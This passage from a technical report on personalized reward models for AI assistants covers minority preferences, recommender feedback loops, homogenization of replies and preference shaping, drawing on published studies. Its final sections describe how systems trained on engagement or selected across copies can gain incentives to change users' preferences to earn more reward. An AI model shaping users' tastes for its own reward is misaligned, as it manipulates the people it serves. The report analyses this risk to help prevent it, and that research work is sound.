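More answers from a user eventually overcome a penalty, but they can't add a missing factor. If nobody in the training data cares about a quality, nothing in training leads the model to learn a factor for it. The regression then can't give that quality any weight for a new user who does care about it, even after a thousand answers.

With few raters, the shared factors may miss a minority taste because none of the raters hold it. A taste held by 5% of people has a 36% chance of being absent from a random sample of 20, the number of workers LoRe used to learn its TL;DR factors. With 100 raters, the chance falls below 1%. But raters are seldom a random sample, and Barreto and colleagues warn that they may not represent the people the model will serve.

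Researchers also remove some users when they clean the data. Bose and colleagues dropped PRISM participants with fewer than six dialogues. Such users leave little data for training or testing, so the choice is understandable, but the published accuracy doesn't cover the participants with the fewest dialogues.

### Unusual tastes in film and music

Recommender researchers call some of these users "grey sheep". *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022), a literature review, defines them as users who don't consistently agree or disagree with any group. The definition fits factor models well, because someone who consistently disagrees with a group is as predictable as someone who consistently agrees with it. None of the recent systems in the review addressed the problem.

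Most of the measurements concern people who like unpopular items. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2019), Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues sorted 6,040 MovieLens users by the share of popular films among the films they had rated. More than half the films rated by the bottom fifth, the niche users, were unpopular. Apart from random choice, every algorithm tested, including two kinds of matrix factorization, recommended a larger share of popular films than users had rated, and the mismatch was greatest for niche users. These users had also rated the most films, so lack of data doesn't explain the result. But the study measured only how popular the recommended films were, and niche users may well enjoy some of the popular ones.

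*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) repeated the analysis on 3,000 Last.fm listeners and also measured accuracy. The difference in popularity mismatch largely disappeared, but listeners with the least mainstream tastes had the highest prediction errors under all four personalized algorithms. With matrix factorization, the average error on a 1,000-point scale was 38.5 for the least mainstream group, 30.6 for the middle group and 37.3 for the most mainstream group. The small gap between the least and most mainstream groups suggests that unusual taste was not the only cause of error. The middle group had the longest listening histories, which probably made its predictions more accurate.

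Accuracy also differs between demographic groups. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) reproduced a 2018 study by Ekstrand and colleagues with a 50-factor model on MovieLens and on about 359,000 Last.fm users. Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men and got steadily worse with age. On Last.fm they were also worse for people from countries with few users, but accuracy showed no such trend with a country's wealth. The best predictor of accuracy was how much a person had used the service, followed by how popular their tastes were. Of the Last.fm users aged 34 or over, 24% were in the lightest-use band, compared with 8% of those aged 19 or 20, so part of the age gap may come from having less data on older users. But poor recommendations may also lead people to use a service less.

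In one exception to this pattern, people on Last.fm with very unusual tastes got better recommendations than people in the middle, perhaps because the system could score well by suggesting artists they already played. An assistant that writes new text can't rely on repeating past choices in this way. The more recent *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) still found the basic gap, with every model except random choice matching users' interest in popular items least well for niche users.

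### What happens to minorities in reward models

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give a formal argument against using one reward model for everyone. Because a pooled model learns the population average, it ends up closer to the larger group. If 80% of users pick a reply nine times in ten and the other 20% pick it one time in ten, the pooled prediction is 74%. That is 16 points from the majority's figure and 64 from the minority's. Their lemma turns this into a lower bound on the distance between the pooled model's parameters θ and the parameters θ_u that would suit group u:

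‖θ − θ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent a reply. Collecting more data doesn't shrink the bound. Once a group is small, its exact size hardly changes the bound, since 1 − η is 0.90 for a tenth of the population and 0.99 for a hundredth.

They then trained pooled reward models on choices that GPT-4 made while playing two groups of users. The last column below weights each group by its size:

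| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Between the 2:1 and 10:1 mixtures, average accuracy rises by four points while accuracy for the minority falls by seven. A developer watching only the average would think the model had improved.

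Chakraborty and colleagues address this by sorting users into groups, learning a reward model for each, and training one language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In the same experiment, GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, chose the resulting replies over the original model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% after training on the 10:1 pooled reward. This is a fairer compromise, but it isn't personalization, because everyone still gets the same model.

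Personalized reward models don't automatically do better. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared several on two sets of simulated users, PersonalLLM and DSP. The models included GPO, which uses a network that takes a user's past choices as input; P-RLHF, which puts a learned vector for each user in front of the prompt; and their own method, PAFO. The minority in PersonalLLM was the 15% of users whose preferences were least widely shared, while in DSP it was three types of user, each 5% of the population.

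| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL and GPO were less accurate for minority users than the pooled model was on PersonalLLM. On DSP, VPL's results were close to the pooled model's, which would fit the collapse that Kim and Kim found, in which every user gets nearly the same profile. The minority tastes were learnable, because a model that Zhao and colleagues trained further on minority data alone reached 86.7% and 82.7% for those users. None of these models is a factor model, and Bose and colleagues report LoRe's accuracy only as an average, so the evidence about factor models is indirect.

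*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern using eight existing reward models as users. One agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed for this user, a model trained only on its choices worked, and a shared personalized model succeeded only partly. By contrast, the five most active TL;DR workers agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so good results on TL;DR are weak evidence that a method protects users with minority preferences.

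One result from real people is reassuring. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted PRISM users into groups of very unequal size. Its reward model, which isn't a factor model, was right on 65.3% of all choices and 65.2% when each group counted equally, so small groups did about as well as large ones on average. The model could still serve a particular group badly, or an unusual person within a well-served group.

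### When a factor model serves a minority better

Chakraborty and colleagues' argument applies to a single score shared by all users, but not necessarily to a factor model. If the ten minority users in the first example disliked detail, a pooled model would predict 10% of their choices correctly, and giving them a negative weight on detail would raise that to 90%. If they cared only about warmth, adding a second factor for warmth would raise the figure from 50% to 90%.

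In practice, users with a minority taste benefit only if enough training users share that taste to let the model learn the corresponding factor, and if each new user answers enough questions where that factor affects their choice.

LoRe's results on simulated PersonalLLM users fit this account. For unseen users, LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.9 points when tastes were very diverse, but by only 3.0 when they were nearly uniform. However, the diverse users were spread evenly over ten types, so the test contained no small minority.

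### Checking accuracy user by user

An audit should first measure the model's accuracy for each user on choices not used to fit it, then report the average for all users and for the worst-served tenth. With few test choices per user, that tenth will look bad by chance. If a model were right 70% of the time for every user, the worst tenth would appear to score about 44% with ten test choices per user, and 62% with 100. An audit can avoid this by using half of the test choices to identify the worst-served users and the other half to measure their accuracy.

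Plotting accuracy against how widely each user's preferences are shared can reveal why a model is less accurate for some users. On PersonalLLM, Zhao and colleagues found a slope of 0.77 for the pooled model, 0.52 for P-RLHF and 0.42 for PAFO. A slope of zero would mean that users with common tastes had no advantage. They also measured inequality between users, but advise reading such measures alongside accuracy, because a model can reduce inequality by serving the majority worse.

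Low accuracy may only mean that a user chooses erratically. Dong and colleagues treat a person's consistency as a ceiling on how well personalization can work, and an auditor can estimate that consistency by asking some questions twice. Someone who follows a stable taste 90% of the time will repeat their answer to 82% of the questions asked twice (0.9² + 0.1²). If a user is that consistent and the model still predicts at chance, the factors are missing something that matters to that user. The gap between 90% and the model's accuracy measures how much of the user's taste the factors leave unexplained.

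### More raters, more factors and knowing when to stop

The most direct remedy is to recruit more raters, particularly people unlike those already in the data, and then add factors if the audit shows that they help. Developers can also give minority users' choices more weight. In Zhao and colleagues' DSP test, reweighting scored 72.7% for the minority, three points above P-RLHF, and 76.4% for the majority, two points below it. PAFO avoided most of that trade-off by training a specialist model for each group and then teaching one model to imitate all of them. Reweighting and PAFO both require the developer to know during training which users belong to the minority.

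A per-user remainder term handles tastes that no group shares. The user's score becomes

w·φ(x, y) + v·e(x, y),

where e(x, y) is the reply's embedding and v is a long list of weights belonging to that user alone, with a strong penalty pulling it towards zero. A new user starts with v = 0 and relies on the shared factors, while a user with many answers can move beyond them. The success of Dong and colleagues' separate model for their minority user suggests that this can work. In recommenders, *Personalized and Multi-View Representation for Federated Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) found that giving each user a separate representation reduced the share of people who received no correct recommendation among new items. The drawback is the amount of data: Shenfeld and colleagues needed more than 500 answers to model one simulated user without help from others. Niche film fans rated more films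 than anyone else, so some unusual users of an assistant may eventually supply that much.

For everyone else, the system can stop using the personal score. Fifteen answers that weren't used in the fit are enough for a rough check. A model that is 90% accurate for a user will almost always predict at least 11 of them correctly, while one that predicts at chance will do so only 6% of the time. Using the pooled model instead is risky for users who fail the check, because they may have tastes that it gets backwards. It would be safer to leave the reply unsteered and ask them to describe in words what they want.

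## Feedback loops and homogenization after deployment

More answers can correct a poor first estimate, but only if they contain new information. Once an assistant is in use, most of the developer's data consists of reactions to replies that the model itself selected. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle in recommenders: the system determines what users see, their reactions become new training data, and small distortions compound over time. With a factor model, the cycle has five steps:

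1. The developer estimates a user's weights from a few answers.
2. The assistant shows the replies that score highest under those weights.
3. The user reacts, and the developer records reactions only to the replies shown.
4. The developer re-estimates the weights from the longer record.
5. From time to time, the developer retrains the shared factors on everyone's records.

Steps 1 to 4 form a personal loop, which can make a mistake about one user persist without affecting anyone else. Step 5 adds a shared loop, through which some users' reactions change the scores of replies to every user.

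In both the personal and shared loops, the system's outputs shape its training data, which can do damage even if users' preferences never change. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of recommender research, distinguishes such loops from those in which users' preferences change in response to what they see.

### Three answers in a row

Suppose a user doesn't care whether replies are warm or cool and picks at random. The chance that their first three answers all favour the warmer reply or all favour the cooler one is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. If all three favour the warmer reply, the regression from the earlier examples (with penalty λ = 1) gives a weight of 0.88 and predicts that the user will choose the warmer reply 71% of the time. The weight's standard error is 0.79, so the estimate is very uncertain. But best-of-N selection uses only the estimate, so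 it shows the warmest candidate every time.

With more factors, such accidents become very likely. If a model has six factors and tests each with three separate questions, a user with no preferences has an 82% chance of giving three matching answers on at least one factor.

If the assistant now shows only warm replies, no later evidence can correct the weight on warmth. When the user compares two equally warm replies, the factor difference on warmth is zero, so their choice gives no information about how much they value it. Thumbs-up clicks can make matters worse. If every reply shown scores 1 on warmth, the chance of approval is σ(w − b), where w is the user's weight on warmth and b is their threshold for approval. Only the difference between w and b can be estimated from the clicks, so a user who loves warmth looks the same as one who is easy to please.

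A developer who assumes that b is zero for everyone will mistake the clicks for evidence of taste. If the user approves 70% of replies of any kind, then after 100 clicks the estimated weight is 0.85, with a standard error of only 0.21. A coincidence therefore looks like a well-established preference, although the user would have approved just as many cool replies.

The loop does little harm to a user with no preference, but more to one who mildly prefers the other style. A user who would choose the cooler reply 60% of the time has a 6% chance of choosing the warmer one three times in a row, and would then get the less welcome style indefinitely. The loop also harms people who want warmth when they are grieving but not when they are doing their taxes, if the first questions cover only one of these situations.

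The error would shrink if the assistant kept letting the user choose between warm and cool replies. Ten more comparisons, split evenly, would lower the indifferent user's weight from 0.88 to 0.36, and 50 would lower it to 0.11. So the error persists more because the assistant stops offering these comparisons than because of the three unlucky answers.

### How the shared factors can drift

The shared loop can remove a factor altogether. PReF keeps the strongest patterns in its table of choices, and the warmth pattern is strong only if many of the recorded pairs differ in warmth. If the assistant shows nearly everyone warm replies, few pairs will differ this way, and the next retraining may drop the warmth factor. Users who prefer cool replies would then have no weight to represent that preference, however many questions they answer.

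The data also gets worse when personalization works well. User A then judges only detailed replies and User B only warm ones, so their records don't overlap enough to separate differences in taste from differences in what they saw.

Testing on the same records may hide the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* points out that adding users' feedback to the test data reinforces bias in the evaluation. A model tested on replies it selected doesn't have to predict users' reactions to the replies it never shows.

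Some developers may use a language model's judgments where user feedback is missing. Bose and colleagues warn that such judges usually rely on a single ranking of replies for everyone, which favours dominant preferences and undervalues minority ones. Factors retrained on those judgments would probably also shift towards dominant preferences.

None of this has been tested directly in a deployed factor model. Old datasets can't be used to test it, because the same people would have to judge newly written replies in the next round of the loop. The nearest documented case is Meta's over-optimized chat model, but its published figures cover engagement and win rates, not variety. Most of the evidence on how loops affect variety therefore comes from recommender systems.

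### What simulated recommenders do

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one, based partly on what they knew of their own tastes and partly on the item's place in a ranked list. They compared six recommenders, including matrix factorization, one that picked at random and an ideal one given everyone's true tastes, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

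To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Similar people should make some of the same choices, so they tested whether this overlap exceeded the overlap under ideal recommendations.

When the researchers trained each recommender only once, after 50 steps, the excess overlap was mild and soon disappeared. When they retrained at every step on all the data collected so far, the excess kept growing under every recommender except the random one, and users got no matching gain in utility. The excess also appeared between users paired at random. It was largest for a recommender that showed everyone the most popular items, and smaller for matrix factorization.

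This is the most relevant simulation for factor models because it isolates the effect of retraining. Chaney and colleagues explain that matrix factorization makes users more similar along the factors it has learned. They also found that the users with the lowest utility had usually become the most similar to their nearest neighbours. They suggest that people whose tastes the factors capture poorly may suffer most, so the feedback loop could widen the gaps these users face from the start. However, the link between similarity and low utility is a correlation and doesn't show which causes the other.

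*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation that started with about a million real ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender, let simulated users accept some of its suggestions, and added those films to the users' profiles. They tried a 50-factor model, a method based on similar users, and a list of the most popular films. Under all three, the average popularity of recommended films rose and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. Both changes were especially large for the factor model.

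The arithmetic behind this is simple. If the recommended films are more popular than the films in the data by an amount θ, then adding K new choices to a dataset of size D raises the data's average popularity by

Kθ / (D + K).

When new choices make up a tenth of the enlarged dataset, the average popularity of its items moves a tenth of the way towards that of the recommendations. The next recommender learns from this data, and the process repeats for as long as the recommended items are more popular on average than those in the data. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, reports that other simulations also found popular items becoming more popular and unpopular ones less so.

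Mansoury and colleagues also compared the film genres in men's and women's profiles. Women were 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the two groups' profiles became much more alike, mostly because women's profiles moved towards the original average, which men's ratings dominated. The simulation probably exaggerates this effect, because simulated users accepted suggestions based only on their place in the list and couldn't reject a film for its genre. The researchers also stress that the users' profiles changed, not their real tastes.

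Simulations like these leave out safeguards that companies use. *What Is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) notes that commercial recommenders typically include algorithms that diversify what people see. The simulations are good evidence that retraining on a system's own results can make users more alike, but they can't show how strong the effect will be in a real product.

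### Diversity within a person and across people

"Homogenization" can mean that each person sees a narrower range of items or that different people see the same items, and one can increase while the other decreases. In an example from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), four users each consume a different item. If a recommender leads all four to consume the same two of those items, each user's variety doubles, but the group now consumes two items instead of four.

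Using a mathematical model and simulations of shoppers, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) found in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* that a recommender can introduce each person to new products while pushing similar people towards the same ones. Customers may therefore sincerely report discovering more even as total sales become more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar also found that basic design choices affect the outcome, so this concentration isn't inevitable.

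Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, the control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The other group saw ten podcasts that a neural network chose using each person's music history.

- **Use.** Personalized suggestions increased the average number of podcasts played by 29%.
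- **Within a person.** Among people who played any podcasts, the variety of categories per person was 11.5% lower with personalized suggestions. The measure was the entropy of each person's listening across categories.
- **Across people.** The difference between listeners' mixtures of categories was 6% greater with personalized suggestions.

Personalization also drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, and they may have narrower tastes, which could skew the result for individuals. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever group they were in, and it was still negative.

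This experiment is a useful guide to what might happen when an assistant switches from a pooled reward model to personal weights, because its control group, like users of a pooled model, got suggestions that suited the average person. The results suggest that the replies each user gets would become more uniform, while replies to different users would become less alike. The experiment doesn't show how a feedback loop would change replies after that, since Spotify chose the suggestions before the experiment and never updated them.

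A larger but less conclusive study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), covers more than 100 million users and measures how similar the songs each user played were to one another. For the vast majority, the songs that algorithms chose were more alike than those the user chose. Users whose listening became more varied over a year had also moved away from algorithmic playlists. The paper describes an association rather than a cause, because people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new.

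Field experiments have produced conflicting results. Holtz and colleagues report that in Lee and Hosanagar's 2019 experiment, recommendations left individual variety unchanged or increased it, and reduced variety across people, which is the reverse of what their own Spotify experiment found. Lee and Hosanagar measured which products sold, while the Spotify experiment measured categories. For example, two people who play different true-crime podcasts differ by product but not by category.

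### Weak evidence for strong filter bubbles

Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for the possibility that personalization isolates people from other viewpoints or content. Tests have found weaker effects than the name suggests. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen, Hui, Harper and colleagues studied MovieLens users over time. The films the site recommended became slightly more alike, but users who watched the recommended films narrowed their viewing less than others did and gave higher ratings. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

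In a simulation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2020), each user's choices narrow over time to increasingly similar items, even without a recommender. Recommendations reduce this narrowing but make users more alike. By contrast, *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify became less alike, after adjusting for the larger range of music they played. This difference grew over time and was greater for heavy users.

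In field studies, whether recommenders increase or reduce diversity depends on the algorithm, the measure and what people would have seen otherwise. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that recommenders narrow what each person sees or make everyone the same. The concern about factor models is more specific. They could narrow what each user sees, and retraining could then make that narrowing hard to detect or undo.

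### Replies that were alike to begin with

A recommender has a varied catalogue to choose from, but an assistant's candidate replies may all resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 25 language models write 50 replies to each of 100 realistic, open-ended requests. It used embeddings to measure the replies' similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies exceeded 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word.

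These figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured one by comparing replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw figures imply.

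Schaeffer and colleagues also looked directly at the metaphors that 15 recent models gave for time, and 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river. The figure was 90.2% in the older replies that Jiang, Chai and colleagues shared with them. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, but they had no sample of human answers, so it is unknown whether people would be more original.

Both studies measured how similar replies were at one point in time and did not follow a model through successive rounds of training on users' reactions. They therefore don't show that a feedback loop caused the similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues do not determine the cause.

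Their work does point to one way reward models could reduce variety. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared the averages with the scores from six reward models. The scores tracked people's ratings less well among replies of similar quality, and where people disagreed. They explain that reward models give different scores to replies that people like equally. Best-of-N would then keep picking the same sort of reply, which would reduce variety without giving people replies they like better. LoRe could have the same weakness, because it builds its factors from an existing reward model's embedding.

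### Spreading replies out or sorting users into styles

Factor weights can make users' replies differ, but only in the ways the factors measure and only as far as the candidates allow. The three replies from the best-of-N example show both limits. They scored (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) on detail and warmth. Suppose each user's two weights add up to one:

| User's weight on detail | Reply the user sees |
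|---|---|
| More than 2/3 | Detailed but cool |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Some of each |
| Less than 1/3 | Warm but thin |

A pooled model with equal weights would give everyone the middle reply. Personalization raises the number of styles from one to three by sorting users into three groups. Users with weights of 0.35 and 0.65 get the same reply, while users with weights of 0.65 and 0.68 get different ones. If the assistant had many candidate replies, spread smoothly between the two extremes, nearly every user could get a different mixture.

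Personalization doesn't add variety in qualities that no factor measures. Suppose the assistant writes metaphors about time, 80% of its candidates mention a river, and the river metaphors are no warmer or more detailed than the others. About 80% of users will then get a river metaphor, whatever their weights on the factors, though some will get a brief, formal one and others a long, friendly one. The contrasts that Shenfeld and colleagues found in PReF's factors, such as formality and conciseness, are also differences in style. A factor model may therefore make an assistant's tone more diverse without making its ideas more diverse.

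Random errors in the weights can also look like diversity. If users who don't care about warmth each made three choices between a warmer and a cooler reply, one in eight would choose the warmer reply every time by chance, and another one in eight the cooler reply. The assistant would then treat these two groups as having opposite tastes. A count of styles would show more variety, but that variety wouldn't reflect what the users wanted.

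The published tests of PReF, LoRe and RFM measured accuracy or win rates, so how much these methods increase the variety of replies is still unknown. A direct test would give the same prompts to a pooled assistant and a personalized one. It would measure, separately for style and ideas, how much replies vary across one user's prompts and between users given the same prompt. Repeating the test after each retraining would show whether the feedback loop was changing either kind of variation.

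### Exploration and its limits

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing a reply that doesn't score highest and learning from the user's reaction. If one reply in 20 offered the user a choice between a warm and a cool version, it would take 200 replies to collect the ten comparisons that lower the indifferent user's weight to 0.36. This is slow for an occasional user but reasonable for a daily one.

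Side-by-side replies take the user more time to read, so a developer may prefer to show a single reply and randomize which one. Thompson sampling does this by drawing a weight at random from the range that the evidence allows and showing the best reply for that weight. After three answers for warmth, the estimate is 0.88 with a standard error of 0.79, so about 13% of draws would be negative and lead to a cool reply. The method explores less as the estimate becomes more certain, which is efficient when the certainty is justified. But after the 100 misread thumbs-up clicks, it would almost never show a cool reply.

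*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) tested how well exploration prevents narrowing. The simulated user's interest in an item could grow or shrink each time the item appeared, an assumption that the other simulations do not make. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed the user five of 100 items. All the recommenders except one that chose at random soon narrowed to about five items. Thompson sampling narrowed more slowly than a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the top items. A method that tried every unseen item first narrowed even more slowly.

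Adding a little noise to the all-knowing recommender's rankings made the user's interests become extreme faster, because the noise helped it find the items that reinforced themselves most strongly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process, so a developer can't assume a little randomness will help.

Increasing the number of available items in proportion to time worked better, and Thompson sampling no longer drove interests to extremes. An assistant that writes new text for every prompt doesn't necessarily avoid the problem in the same way. The items in this model can also stand for categories, and a factor model with six factors has a fixed set of qualities to favour. Its new replies could all be warm, for example, which would give the user no new style to react to.

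Exploration also requires varied candidates. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, asking for startling imagery or for something other than the obvious metaphor reduced the most common idea's share from 48% of classifiable replies to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the replies were any better. Varying the prompt is an easy way to widen the choice, but these results don't show that users will find more replies they like.

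### Correcting for what users saw

Developers can also correct the data they already have, provided that they logged which replies each user saw and how likely the assistant was to show them. The standard method divides each reaction by the probability of showing that reply. Suppose the assistant shows an indifferent user warm replies 90% of the time and cool ones 10% of the time, and the user approves 70% of both:

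| | Warm | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Replies shown, out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Thumbs-up clicks | 63 | 7 |
| Clicks divided by the chance of showing the reply | 70 | 70 |

The raw clicks favour warmth by nine to one, but the corrected totals are equal. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues applied weighting in their simulation with repeated retraining and found that it could both raise utility and reduce homogenization. They urge developers to at least log what the recommender was doing when users made their choices.

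The correction works only with some exploration, because if the assistant never shows cool replies, there are no reactions to reweight. The result is also noisy when cool replies are rare. With only ten of them, their approval rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the warm ones, and each click on a cool reply counts nine times as much as a click on a warm one.

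It would be safer to reserve some randomly chosen pairs for retraining the shared factors and others for testing them. If many users judge the same reserved pairs, their judgments also provide the overlap that PReF needs. Chaney and colleagues warn that held-out data collected under one recommender favours similar recommenders, so a test on ordinary records could make a new design look worse than it is.

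Letting old reactions decay in weight is easier but does less. In the three-answer example, halving the weight of the early answers lowers the estimate from 0.88 to 0.55, and halving it again lowers it to 0.32. The estimate stays positive, so best-of-N on this factor alone still picks the warmest reply. Decay can change the reply if the personal score is a correction to a pooled score, because the correction can become too small to outweigh the pooled preference.

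Giving old answers less weight over time can even backfire if the developer treats clicks on warm replies as evidence of the user's preference. The early comparisons, the only times the user chose between warm and cool replies, lose weight first, so the estimate ends up depending entirely on the misleading clicks. Old answers should lose weight only if the assistant keeps asking for new comparisons to replace them.

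## When the system changes what users prefer

Preference shaping is a change in what a user wants caused by the system serving that user. People's tastes change, and an assistant they talk to every day may be one of the causes. A feedback loop can also distort a user's weights even when their preferences stay the same.

A change in a user's preferences is hard to recognize in the data. Suppose a user's estimated weight on warmth rises from 0.4 to 1.2 over six months. The user may have liked warm replies all along, and their later answers corrected a poor first estimate. The assistant may have stopped showing cool replies while approving clicks on warm ones accumulated. Or six months of warm replies may have made the user want more warmth than before, which is the only one of these cases in which the user's preferences changed.

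### One weight for two different histories

A factor model does not record when a taste began. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) point out in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* that matrix factorization assumes a user's weights are static. The regression adds up one term for each answer, so the order of the answers does not affect the result.

Suppose a user compares 20 pairs of replies, and in each pair one reply is a point warmer than the other. The user picks the warmer reply in five of the first ten pairs and eight of the last ten. With the same penalty as in the earlier examples (λ = 1), the weight is 0.51, and the model predicts the user will choose the warmer reply 62% of the time. A user with a steady preference who made the same 13 warm choices in a different order would get the same weight.

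Checking the dates of a user's answers helps only a little. If the user's true rate stayed at 65%, two sets of ten answers would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance. A developer would need about 40 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 50% to 80%.

Even a clear change in a user's tastes wouldn't show that the system caused it, since the user may have started a stressful job. To test this, a developer could give a random group of users unsteered replies over the same months, ask both groups the same questions at the start and the end, and compare how much their tastes changed. Re-estimating the weights more often would only fit the model to the new tastes, so its predictions would stay accurate and the change would look like good personalization.

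### When changing the user pays

Suppose a student uses an assistant for maths homework. At first the student scores a hint at 5 and a full solution at 4. After two full solutions the student has lost patience with hints, and now scores a solution at 8 and a hint at 3. These are the student's scores at the time, all invented:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
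| Solutions only | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

A system that maximizes the score of each reply separately gives a hint every time, because a hint scores 5 and a solution scores 4. It has no incentive to change the student's preferences, since it doesn't count a gain in turn three when it chooses a reply in turn one. A system that maximizes the total over five turns gives solutions, which first come out ahead at three turns, with a total of 16 against 15 for hints.

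The first system can still change the student's preferences by accident. If the student had scored solutions at 6 from the start, the system would have given solutions immediately, and the student would still have lost patience with hints.

Researchers have used best-of-N and reward-guided decoding with factor models to optimize one reply at a time. The incentive to change users' preferences appears when a developer trains the system for user satisfaction over a whole conversation or months of use.

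Whether the solutions are really better depends on who does the scoring. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this choice explicit. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions, by giving the person a changeable state θ. It covers whatever affects the person's judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter it. The total score is then

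Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)),

where s is the situation, a is the system's action and t is the turn. The developer has to decide which θ to use at each turn. For the student, three natural choices give different totals:

| Who scores all five turns | Hints only | Solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| The student as they are at each turn | 25 | 32 |
| The student as they were at the start | 25 | 20 |
| The student as solutions have made them | 15 | 40 |

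The student prefers hints at first but solutions later, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call such cases normatively ambiguous.

They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. A system that counts each turn's score as it happens will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average score available after the change is higher than the best average without it. The student example meets the condition on scores, because the average is 8 after the change and at best 5 without it.

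Planning only one turn ahead doesn't reliably prevent a system from influencing users, because it removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender that considers only the next click shows it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

### How selection can bring the incentive back

A developer who trains on one reply at a time can bring the incentive back without noticing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learning program behaves as though it weren't there. The paper uses small tests to find what reveals such an incentive.

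In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its immediate reward should refuse, and programs with ordinary training nearly always did. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, although each one still learned only from immediate rewards. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at selection, so they survived. Cooperation is harmless here, but it represents any behavior that increases later rewards by changing the environment.

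Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Simulated users became more interested in the topics they were shown, and they came back less often if they disliked the top story. Over 20 runs, selection among copies of the program made predictions accurate sooner but also moved users' interests faster and further. The researchers had programmed the users to change, so the result shows only that selection increased the changes. They tried to prevent this by rotating the programs among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small tests but failed in the recommender.

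A company runs a similar selection process if it trains on single replies but keeps whichever version of its model earns the most engagement over several weeks. Meta has used live engagement tests to judge versions of its chat model. It has published no evidence that these tests favoured versions that changed users' preferences, but scoring replies one at a time would not have prevented this.

### If tastes follow the replies

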